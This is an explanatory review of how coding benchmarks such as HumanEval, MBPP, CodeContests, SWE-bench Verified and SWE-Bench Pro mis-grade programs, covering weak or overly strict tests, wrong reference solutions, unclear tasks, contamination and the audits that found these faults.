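Unlike HumanEval, programming contests have a huge stock of human-written programs that a contest site has already judged right or wrong. Researchers can run these programs against a benchmark's tests to measure how often the tests accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. But the sites rarely publish their tests, so benchmark developers have to generate their own.

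DeepMind researchers working on AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems, estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests in existing datasets were wrong (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). They generated many additional tests for their own dataset, CodeContests, and brought the figure down to 4%.

The new tests also rejected correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran CodeContests' tests on the correct solutions that come with the dataset. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, at least one of these solutions failed. One cause was that many of the tests came from mutating existing inputs without regard to the problem's rules, so an input might be zero where the problem specified a positive number. Another cause was that some problems have several right answers, but the tests accepted only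 one.

On a much larger scale, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 right and 100 wrong programs for each. For more than 4,000 problems, CodeContests' tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the right ones. A model that solved one of these problems would usually get no credit, yet the tests would look very strict to anyone who checked only whether they catch errors.

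To find the cause, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a validator for each problem, which is a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of CodeContests' 1.18 million generated tests passed. Their replacement, CodeContests+, screens all its tests with validators. It also has a checker for each problem, which tests whether an output is acceptable instead of comparing it with a single stored answer. This matters for tasks such as ordering *n* jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, which can have as many as *n*! right answers.

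The smallest version of CodeContests+ has about 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests. Even so, its tests correctly judged at least 90% of right programs and at least 90% of wrong ones on over 80% more problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a validator can overlook a rule and let some invalid tests through. The contest sites' verdicts, which serve as the truth here, can also be wrong. One problem in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an incorrect test.

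Tests can still accept wrong programs after invalid inputs are removed. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates inputs meant to break wrong contest solutions, examined a random sample of 2,000 problems. With invalid inputs removed, CodeContests' tests accepted 99% of correct programs on problems that need no special checker, but they also accepted about 24% of wrong ones. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that, after experts added to its generated tests, they accepted every correct solution and rejected every wrong one that its makers had collected. A new program may still contain a mistake that none of those solutions had.

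### Repository tasks

The simplest stricter tests for SWE-bench are the project test files that its harness does not run. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran all the project's tests on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. After excluding unreliable tests and those that check only coding style, the study found that an average of 7.8% of the patches broke something that worked with the gold patch. The agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

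Generating new tests is harder for a repository than for a single function, because each test has to go in a suitable file, import the right parts of the project and often set up a database or other dependencies. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to choose the location and write the test. They then ran the new tests on the gold patch and on patches that had passed the original tests, and two of them read the cases where the results differed.

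One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original test had values missing from both *x* and *y*. A patch by an IBM agent passed it, but the patched function stopped with an error when values were missing only from *x*.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in SWE-bench's harness, which determines which tests passed by searching a test run's printed output. When an entry ran over two lines, the harness could mistake a comment for the name of a test. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the search changed the lists of required tests for 54% of tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. With the new tests and the fix together, Yu and colleagues identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. The ranks of 18 of 44 agents changed on Lite, as did those of 11 of 45 on Verified. Scores at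 the top changed little. Amazon's first-place agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% on Verified, level with the agent that had been second.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, examined the same 500 tasks more closely and found their tests much weaker than the small correction might suggest. Its method first traces which lines of code affect, or depend on, the lines that the gold patch changed, and has a model write tests that run them. The model then writes mutants, which are altered versions of the gold patch that contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. If it does and the improved tests still accept it, the system writes another test to reject it.

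For example, one task involves an astronomy file format that marks missing values with the word `NO`. The fix should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted only `NO` and `no` passed every existing test, so the tests needed a case such as `No`.

The table compares the three sets of stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified. The figures for UTBoost and SWE-ABS cover the same patches, by the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025.

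| Stricter tests | Passing patches re-graded | Share overturned | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

UTBoost's tests overturned at least one pass on 10 of the 500 tasks, and SWE-ABS's did so on 251. A low count of false passes may therefore mean only that the search was weak. SWE-ABS's tests aimed at lines not yet run added little, as in Liu and colleagues' reduction experiment. They raised the average fall from 10.3 to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants raised it to 14.6.

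The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed places, some by more than ten. But their original scores had spanned only 8.4 points, while the drops ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points. Yu and colleagues also re-graded 29 models that all used the same simple agent software. These models' original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and none moved more than three places. Weak tests had little effect on comparisons between models far apart in ability, but they made the order at the top of the leaderboard unreliable.

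SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages, has harder tasks but no better tests. The best agent originally scored only 45.9% on it. When Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for 150 of its tasks, scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points. They chose these tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, so the fall may be smaller on the benchmark as a whole.

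### When a different answer is a wrong answer

All these methods use a reference solution to define correct behavior. A patch that behaves differently may be wrong, or it may be another acceptable way to resolve the issue.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* uses a tool called PatchDiff, which prompts a model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with another. To exclude tests that fail at random, PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once in 20 with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the 877 passing patches. Removing all of those patches would have lowered the three agents' scores by an average of 17.3 points.

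The researchers then examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that had begun to reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch turned the check off entirely in the setting where this happened, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

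One undecided case involved saving and reloading a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. After reloading, the figure's drawing surface was available with the gold patch but empty with the agent's patch. The issue asked only that saving stop causing an error.

The study estimates that 11% of passing patches are wrong, counting only those the researchers were sure about. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The 19.8% in SWE-ABS lies between the two, although it covers a different group of agents. Much of the uncertainty comes from the issues themselves, and more tests cannot remove it.

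Yu and colleagues call the patches they overturned incorrect. To justify this, their system looks for tests tied too closely to the gold patch, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them. They also inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 still had this fault. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain data. The gold patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. The issue did not ask for this limit, but a generated test enforced it and so failed patches that had fixed the crash.

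Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating their main results. When they left out the 53 tasks, the stricter tests overturned 1,683 passes (15.2%) instead of 2,184, and the average fall was 11.2 points. They also sorted 100 of the overturned patches by type of error, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that were actually correct, so this exercise does not provide an independent check.

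Some of the remaining cases are debatable. One Django task asks for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and a new test supplies a number as the password. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed the original tests but failed this one. Passing a number would cause an error, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords. Whether those patches are wrong depends on how much a programmer should infer from the request.

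If a reference solution is wrong, the expected outputs generated from it can be wrong too, and adding tests then makes a correct program more likely to fail. After finding defects in more than a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all of them before generating tests. That was feasible for 164 short functions, but rewriting SWE-bench's gold patches would mean solving hundreds of issues in large projects again. UTBoost and SWE-ABS both start from the developers' original patches.

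## Wrong reference solutions and unclear tasks in HumanEval and MBPP

To check HumanEval's canonical solutions, Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to each of the 164 tasks and ran both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, one of the two had to be wrong. They found 18 defects in the canonical solutions, equal to 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were slow performance even on inputs of reasonable size.

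### Two wrong canonical solutions

HumanEval/124 asks for a function, `valid_date`, that checks a date written as month, day and year. The docstring allows 31 days in seven of the months, 30 in four and 29 in February. The canonical solution has a separate check for each of these three groups and rejects the date if any of the conditions is true. In the copy on Hugging Face, the condition for the 30-day months is:

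```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

The other two conditions have the same form, with limits of 31 and 29. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition above is true for any day after the 30th, whatever the month, and the one meant for February is true for any day after the 29th. The function therefore returns `False` for 12-31-1999 and for every other 30th or 31st. Putting brackets around each `or` expression would fix the error.

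None of the task's 16 tests includes a valid date on the 30th or 31st. The two that use a 31st have invalid dates, one in April and one in a nonexistent month 21.

HumanEval/140 asks for a function that replaces each space in a string with an underscore, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. The canonical solution handles spaces at the end of the string separately:

```python
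if end - start > 2:
    new_text += "-"
elif end - start > 0:
    new_text += "_"
```

Here `end - start` is the number of trailing spaces. The last line adds one underscore whether there are one or two. For the letter `a` followed by two spaces, the function returns `a_`, but the docstring requires `a__`. Only one of the five tests ends in a space, and it expects one underscore, so the tests don't reveal the error.

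The table shows how the error in `valid_date` affects two submissions, depending on whether someone adds a test for 12-31-1999 and where that test's expected output comes from.

| Submission | Original 16 tests | Extra test, output from the canonical solution | Extra test, correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the docstring | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Omits the brackets | Pass | Pass | Fail |

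The original tests pass both the faulty program and the correct one, so the 18 defects do not mean that HumanEval marked correct programs wrong on 18 tasks.

### Why the usual check misses a shared mistake

Running a reference solution on its tests, as Austin and colleagues did for MBPP, only reveals disagreements between the two. It misses an error if the tests don't include any input on which the solution is wrong, as in `valid_date`, or if the solution and tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

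*MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an MBPP task that asks for "the perimeter of a cylinder". The reference solution returns twice the sum of the diameter and the height, which is the perimeter of the cylinder's rectangular side view. For a diameter of 2 and a height of 4, the solution returns 12 and the assert requires 12. Running the solution against this test cannot reveal that "perimeter" has no standard meaning for a cylinder, or that another programmer might choose a different formula.

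A second solution by someone else is a better check, but it can still miss the error if both people misread the unclear wording in the same way.

Prompts can also contain mistakes. The docstring of HumanEval/47 gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. The correct median is 8. The canonical solution returns this value, and a test requires it. Running the solution on its tests does not check the docstring's examples, but running it on those examples as well would have caught this error.

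### What changed when people repaired MBPP

For their edited set of 426 MBPP tasks, Austin and colleagues made sure each had a clear statement, a standard function signature and tests that matched the text. They then compared the old and new versions of 100 tasks. They had changed the problem statement in 56, the tests in 30, and at least one of the two in 71.

A task counted as solved if at least one of 80 samples passed. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 63% of the original tasks and 79% of the edited ones, and the share of its samples that passed rose from 20.78% to 31.85%. Two smaller models also solved more tasks after the edits, rising from 35% to 45% and from 48% to 61%.

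The largest model solved 16 tasks only in the edited version and none only in the original, but about two of those 16 had not been edited, so some of the change was due to chance. Besides removing errors, the edits added missing details, which make a task fairer but may also make it easier.

To see which edits mattered, Austin and colleagues examined the 38 tasks where a model's result differed between the versions. The table groups the main corrections. Some tasks had more than one, and nine had none.

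| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail in the statement | 16 | Not mentioning that a nested list has to be flattened before summing |
| Unstated form of input or output | 6 | Not mentioning that the function must return a list of lists |
| Odd signature in the tests | 6 | Expecting a list written out as a string instead of a list |
| Faulty floating-point comparison | 4 | Requiring exact equality between decimal results |
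| Order-sensitive comparison | 2 | Rejecting the right unique values in a different order |
| Plain error in a test | 1 | – |

Exact comparison is a problem because computers store most decimals approximately, so two correct formulas can give results that differ in the last digit. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. These counts cover only tasks whose results changed, so they do not measure how common each fault is in MBPP as a whole.

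Dai and colleagues found similar faults by examining the errors of strong models such as GPT-4. They attributed 18.82% of the errors on MBPP to the tasks: 10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or wrong tests.

One example asks for the missing number in a sorted list. The function receives the list and a number `N`, which the statement does not explain. GPT-4 treated `N` as the length of the list and subtracted the list's sum from the sum of the complete list. This passes the first two asserts, where `N` is the length. In the third, the list has six items but `N` is 5, so GPT-4's program returns −3 instead of 4. The reference solution uses a binary search, which happens to work with the wrong length.

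Another task asks for the product of the "non-repeated" elements in a list. This could mean the product of the distinct values, or of only the values that occur once. In three of the asserts that Dai and colleagues reproduce, the only repeated number is 1, so both readings give the same product. Another assert also repeats 4 and 5, and it requires 2,520, the product of the distinct values. A program that multiplies only the values that occur once returns 126 and fails, even though the task's wording allows that reading.

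Whether a task is unclear can also depend on the prompt. Dai and colleagues list a test that calls a function by the misspelled name `rearange_string`, where GPT-4 wrote `rearrange_string`. MBPP's standard prompt includes the asserts, so a model given that prompt could copy the misspelling.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) added unclear, incomplete or contradictory wording to HumanEval and MBPP tasks. Even small flaws lowered scores substantially, though larger models' scores tended to fall less. In Austin and colleagues' comparison, however, the largest model gained most from the repairs. These results are compatible. A strong model may handle some poor wording, but many of the tasks it still fails may have tests that check for something the text never mentioned.

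### Corrections after release

MBPP+ inherited many of the original tasks' problems. According to a change log reproduced on the *evalplus* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the maintainers removed broken tasks in April 2024, reducing the set from 399 to 378. They told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points, which is roughly the effect of removing 21 tasks if models had been failing nearly all of them. For example, a model that passed 279 of the remaining tasks and none of the removed ones would go from 69.9% to 73.8%.

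In June 2024 the maintainers improved three more reference solutions, for tasks 459, 102 and 559. In the log, they credited Eval Arena, a project by Sida Wang, Alex Gu and colleagues that compares models task by task. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page, the project looked for tasks on which better models tended to do worse, a sign that the grader may be wrong. Of the ten most suspicious MBPP+ tasks, seven were faulty on inspection. One had a wrong reference answer, three contradicted their instructions and three were underspecified. HumanEval had fewer suspicious tasks, and all of them passed inspection.

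This method can find a mistake that the reference solution and tests share, because it uses a pattern across many models. It fails if the strongest models make the same mistake.

HumanEval+ also needed repairs, even though Liu and colleagues had rewritten and tested every reference solution before its release. The log lists several later rounds of fixes to contracts, inputs and reference solutions, affecting more than a tenth of the tasks. These include task 140, the one about spaces, and task 32, which was fixed in three separate rounds.

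More recently, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) reviewed all of HumanEval by hand for *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* and produced a revised version, HumanEvalNext. This took over 100 hours, followed by 16 hours of independent review. They found incorrect canonical solutions, wrong tests and vague descriptions, and report that versions of HumanEval in other programming languages had copied the original faults. They also write that versions with extra tests generated expected outputs from the incorrect solutions. This cannot be true of all of HumanEval+, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions, although the change log confirms that some faults survived.

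Ten models scored an average of 31.22 percentage points lower on HumanEvalNext than on HumanEval. Koohestani and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder and added many edge cases, so the drop doesn't measure how far errors had inflated the old scores. They did the same with 100 MBPP tasks, raising the average number of tests from 3 to 12.35, and scores fell by 13.4 points. Austin and colleagues' repairs, by contrast, had raised the largest model's score by 16 points. Clearer task statements remove false fails and stricter tests remove false passes, so scores can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

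For the MBPP revision, Koohestani and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task's statement, solution and tests. Their software accepted a task if the solution passed all the new tests. If the solution failed some but passed more tests than the original task had, the software could keep only the tests it passed. This procedure can preserve a mistake that the solution and tests share, and it may discard a correct test because it exposes an error in the solution. The researchers then reviewed the tasks themselves, which they considered necessary to ensure quality.

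### Has a model that matches a wrong reference guessed or remembered?

When a model's answer contains the same mistake as a reference solution, the model may have seen that solution in training, or it may have made the mistake independently. The match is stronger evidence of memorization when models that haven't seen the benchmark rarely make the mistake. Omitting the brackets in `valid_date` is an ordinary slip that a model could have learned from other public code. If a quarter of models that had never seen the task made it, a match would raise the odds of memorization by at most a factor of four. A peculiar mistake that only one such model in a hundred made could raise the odds by a factor of up to a hundred.

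Koohestani and colleagues report that in December 2023 ChatGPT gave 15 as the median in HumanEval/47, which they take as a sign of contamination. But a model can also get 15 through an off-by-one error, by averaging the fourth and fifth numbers in the sorted list instead of the third and fourth. And if the prompt includes the docstring, a model can copy the wrong answer from there.

The Eval Arena comparison is more informative because it includes other models. On MBPP tasks 459 and 615, CodeGen-6B and two other models gave the incorrect reference solution, while most models gave the correct answer. On task 581, Claude and GPT models gave answers that were less wrong than the reference. *Eval Arena* treats this as evidence that they had not memorized the reference, but a model may have seen a solution and still produce a better one. This evidence is therefore weaker than when a model's answer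 repeats an unusual error in the reference.

Several experiments could help show whether a model makes the mistake from memory or through an ordinary slip. Researchers could remove the asserts and examples that reveal the wrong answer, then reword the task and rename the function. A model relying on memory should make the mistake less often as the prompt differs more from the published text, while one making an ordinary slip should keep making it. Testing models trained before the benchmark was published would show how common the mistake is among models that haven't seen the benchmark. Variable names and unnecessary lines copied from the reference solution would also suggest memory.

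Searching the training data also helps, but the results depend on what is searched. Austin and colleagues searched their models' training data and found that only 32 of MBPP's 974 reference solutions had more than half of their lines in any one document. Dai and colleagues used a tool that detects leaked test items and flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set as contaminated. They also found many of the problems on public sites such as GeeksforGeeks, though a problem's presence online shows only that a model could have seen it.

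### A few faulty tasks among the best models

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so each is worth 0.61 percentage points. Suppose three of them have tests that require a wrong answer. A model that solves every task correctly passes 161 and scores 98.2%. A model that solves only 159 correctly, but gives the required wrong answers on the three faulty tasks, passes 162 and ranks higher with 98.8%. A score of 100% would be evidence that a model had guessed or remembered the wrong answers that the tests require.

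MBPP+'s maintainers later removed 21 tasks from its first release. If passing those tasks required matching an error, a model that solved all the others would have scored 94.7%. Among models close to that limit, differences of one or two points could depend on which models happened to match the errors.

Among models that are further apart, the number of tasks can matter more than their quality. In the Eval Arena comparison, MBPP+ ranked the models within each series by size, as expected, but HumanEval+ did not, even though HumanEval's tasks seemed better on inspection. MBPP+ has more than twice as many tasks, which reduces random error.

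The project estimated that two models have to differ by at least 6.7 points on HumanEval or HumanEval+, about 11 tasks, for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies still report smaller gaps. According to LLM Reference's *humaneval plus* page, Baidu's model card for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base in November 2026 gave a score of 82.3% on HumanEval+, seven tasks more than the highest of the three other scores beside it, 78.0%.

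When scores are near the ceiling, the threshold can be lower because models disagree on fewer tasks. If one model passes six tasks that another fails, and the second passes none that the first fails, a standard sign test puts the probability of a result at least this lopsided arising by chance at about 3%. But the test assumes that the grader is right. If all six tasks have faulty references, the gap may recur in every repeat of the evaluation, and only reading the tasks would reveal the cause.

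## Expert audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

A repository task takes longer to review than a HumanEval function, because the reviewer has to understand part of a large project before deciding whether a different patch would also resolve the issue. Even so, engineers have reviewed SWE-bench and its successors several times since 2024. Each review removed some faults, but a later review found more.

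### How developers chose SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software work on their own, but some of the tasks looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks whether this is intended. A developer could make the parameter work or remove it. The hidden test accepts only a patch that issues a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will soon be removed) in the exact words the project's developers settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent does not see.

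OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to have 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings on each measure. It discarded every task with a 2 or 3 on either measure, along with tasks that had another major fault.

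This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Among all the tasks reviewed, at least one developer objected to the issue text in 38.3% and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that such a strict rule would also remove some good tasks. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks.

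The developers had rating scales only for faults that lead to false fails. They could report tests that accept wrong patches, but only in a free-text field.

### False passes and leaked answers in SWE-Bench+

Two months later, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) looked for the opposite error in 251 patches by SWE-agent, running GPT-4, that had passed all their tests on the full SWE-bench. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 91 correct. For another 82, the issue or its comments on GitHub contained the solution. They attributed the remaining 78 to weak tests: 37 patches were incomplete, 32 were wrong, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch.

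The paper gives two corrected scores in place of the original 12.47%. Counting only the 91 correct patches gives 3.97% of the 2,294 tasks. Subtracting the 160 doubtful patches from the 286 passes originally reported gives 5.49%.

Both figures are too harsh. A patch copied from the issue still resolves it, so it is not a false pass, although it is poor evidence of skill. Some of the verdicts also look doubtful. In the paper's example of a wrong patch, the task was to let a program loop backwards over Django's `OrderedSet`, which stores its items as the keys of a dictionary. Aleithan and colleagues write that the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses only the keys and so gives different output. But looping backwards over a Python dictionary returns its keys, so the two patches should return the same items.

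SWE-bench Verified had the same faults. Aleithan and colleagues examined the agent's patches for the 112 Verified tasks it had passed and judged 25 of them (22%) wrong or incomplete. For another 37 tasks, they found the solution in the issue or discussion.

They then built a new set of 548 tasks from issues that were newer than the models' training data and did not contain the solution. This dealt with the leaks, but the tests still came from pull requests. They report that, on average, about 68% of the patches that passed on the new set did not resolve the issue. Most of these patches changed different files or functions from the gold patch, which is a reason to look closely at them but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

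### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 often failed

By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

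They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of all the tasks, requiring details of the original developer's implementation, and too wide in 18.8%, checking for functionality the issue did not describe. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct patches should be most common among those. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Even when o3 regularly passes a task, the tests may accept wrong patches or reject correct ones that differ from o3's. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Its *SWE-bench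 Verified* page cites that estimate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asks for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram as `a : String`. The original developer wrote a new helper function for this, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name:

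```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a patch gives the helper another name, or does the same work inside an existing function, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to keep such tasks out of SWE-bench by looking for errors about missing names, and three developers later approved this one for Verified.

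In sympy-18199, the tests are too wide. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that it misses the root 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because both 0⁵ and 17² are multiples of 17. A short extra check would fix this, but the developer's pull request also resolved two other issues and added support for values of *p* that are not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, while the task description contains only the one about the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

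OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized some of the original fixes. It stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks were ready.

### The design of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these tasks, 731 are public, and Scale AI keeps the others private, including 276 based on code bought from startups. A reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files on average, compared with 32.8 lines in SWE-bench.

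Scale AI tried to make the tests fair by giving the agent more information. Each task has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements, which people wrote with the gold patch and tests in view. If a test checks the exact wording of a log message, the requirements are supposed to include that wording. An interface section can also give the names and inputs of any functions or classes the task adds or changes. Under this scheme, the agent would have been told to create `get_annotation` in the pylint task.

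Reviewers also checked each FAIL_TO_PASS test and dropped those that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. The makers ran the tests on the gold patch several times and excluded tasks whose results varied.

To show the value of this work, Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface sections and ran two models on the problem statements alone. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attributed the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent does not know what form the solution must take. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They acknowledged that a task's tests may still reject correct solutions.

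### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* needed corrections within months. A notice in its repository, dated February 9, announces the removal of some tests that were never meant to be included or had gone out of date, such as tests that passed only in 2025.

Two weeks later OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and the next day an independent reviewer objected. The reviewer had used Claude to compare the descriptions and tests of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and concluded that the benchmark was much worse than Verified. Many of the tests were too lenient. For example, one task in the forum software NodeBB requires a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Many requirements sections also specified far more than the tests checked and gave away details of the gold patch.

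The audit also found a task whose tests require a wrong answer. Flipt is a program that developers use to switch features of an application on or off for chosen users. Its rules can check whether a value "is one of" or "is not one of" the items in a list. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The correct result is true, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They corrected this later, but SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from the earlier version. The gold patch passes because it contains the same mistake, and an agent that implements the operator as its name implies will fail.

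Anyone can confirm the flipt error by reading the test, but the audit relies on Claude's judgment about whether a list of requirements gives away too much. The audit sampled tasks at random, though, so its findings represent the whole benchmark better than a review of difficult tasks would.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's own audit, which followed in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to each task's repository ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The kinds of fault identified by the two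 reviews overlapped in 74% of cases.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt does not specify. OpenAI had previously called these tests narrow.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. In the February audit, OpenAI had described the same mismatch as tests that were too wide.
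- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent toward behavior that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalog, in which the description asks for one space and the hidden test requires two.

OpenAI summarized the result as about 30% broken tasks and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate counts faults only in tasks that the filter flagged, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the other 445. The pipeline also drew on records of failed attempts, and a task whose weak tests let every model pass has none. This may be why OpenAI found low-coverage tests in only 4.1% of tasks (by the agents' count) or 9.4% (by the engineers'), while the independent reviewer found that lenient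 tests were common.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of both audits without its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, outsiders can check the examples but not the totals. OpenAI had released all the developers' ratings from 2024, and other researchers have since used them.

### The makers repair their benchmark

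Scale AI published a revised set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in October 2026 with Reflection AI, the new employer of one of the benchmark's two lead authors. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They write that faults in the tasks cause a growing share of the remaining failures as agents improve.

In the last round of auditing, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. Dan and colleagues also ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, and had a language model decide whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the possible problems flagged by these steps. If a test checked behavior that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions, unless that would give away the solution.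 They did not loosen tests to fit the instructions. If the tests were at fault, they generally discarded the task.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues accepted the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Unlike running the gold patch, this check shows that someone can pass the tests by working from the instructions alone, but it covers only one alternative solution.

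One repaired task asked agents to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test required `Sample`, but agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`. No agent solved the task until the engineers added to the instructions that the `.app` ending should be removed. All five systems in the comparison then solved it.

Studying failed attempts revealed 39 faulty tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. A reviewer who only reads a test has to imagine a reasonable patch that the test would reject, but a capable agent's failed attempt may be such a patch. This may also explain why the screening for Verified missed so many faults in 2024, when GPT-4o could solve only a third of the tasks that passed the screening.

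The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the public set. For 247 of them, the main fault was in the grading scripts or the environment. For example, some scripts ran a repository's whole test suite when only a few tests counted toward the grade. Another 21 had miscellaneous edits or no confirmed fault. The remaining 212, or 29% of the public set, had unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked answers or insufficient tests. This 29% is a better comparison than the 66% for OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although the categories differ and the two groups of tasks may not match.

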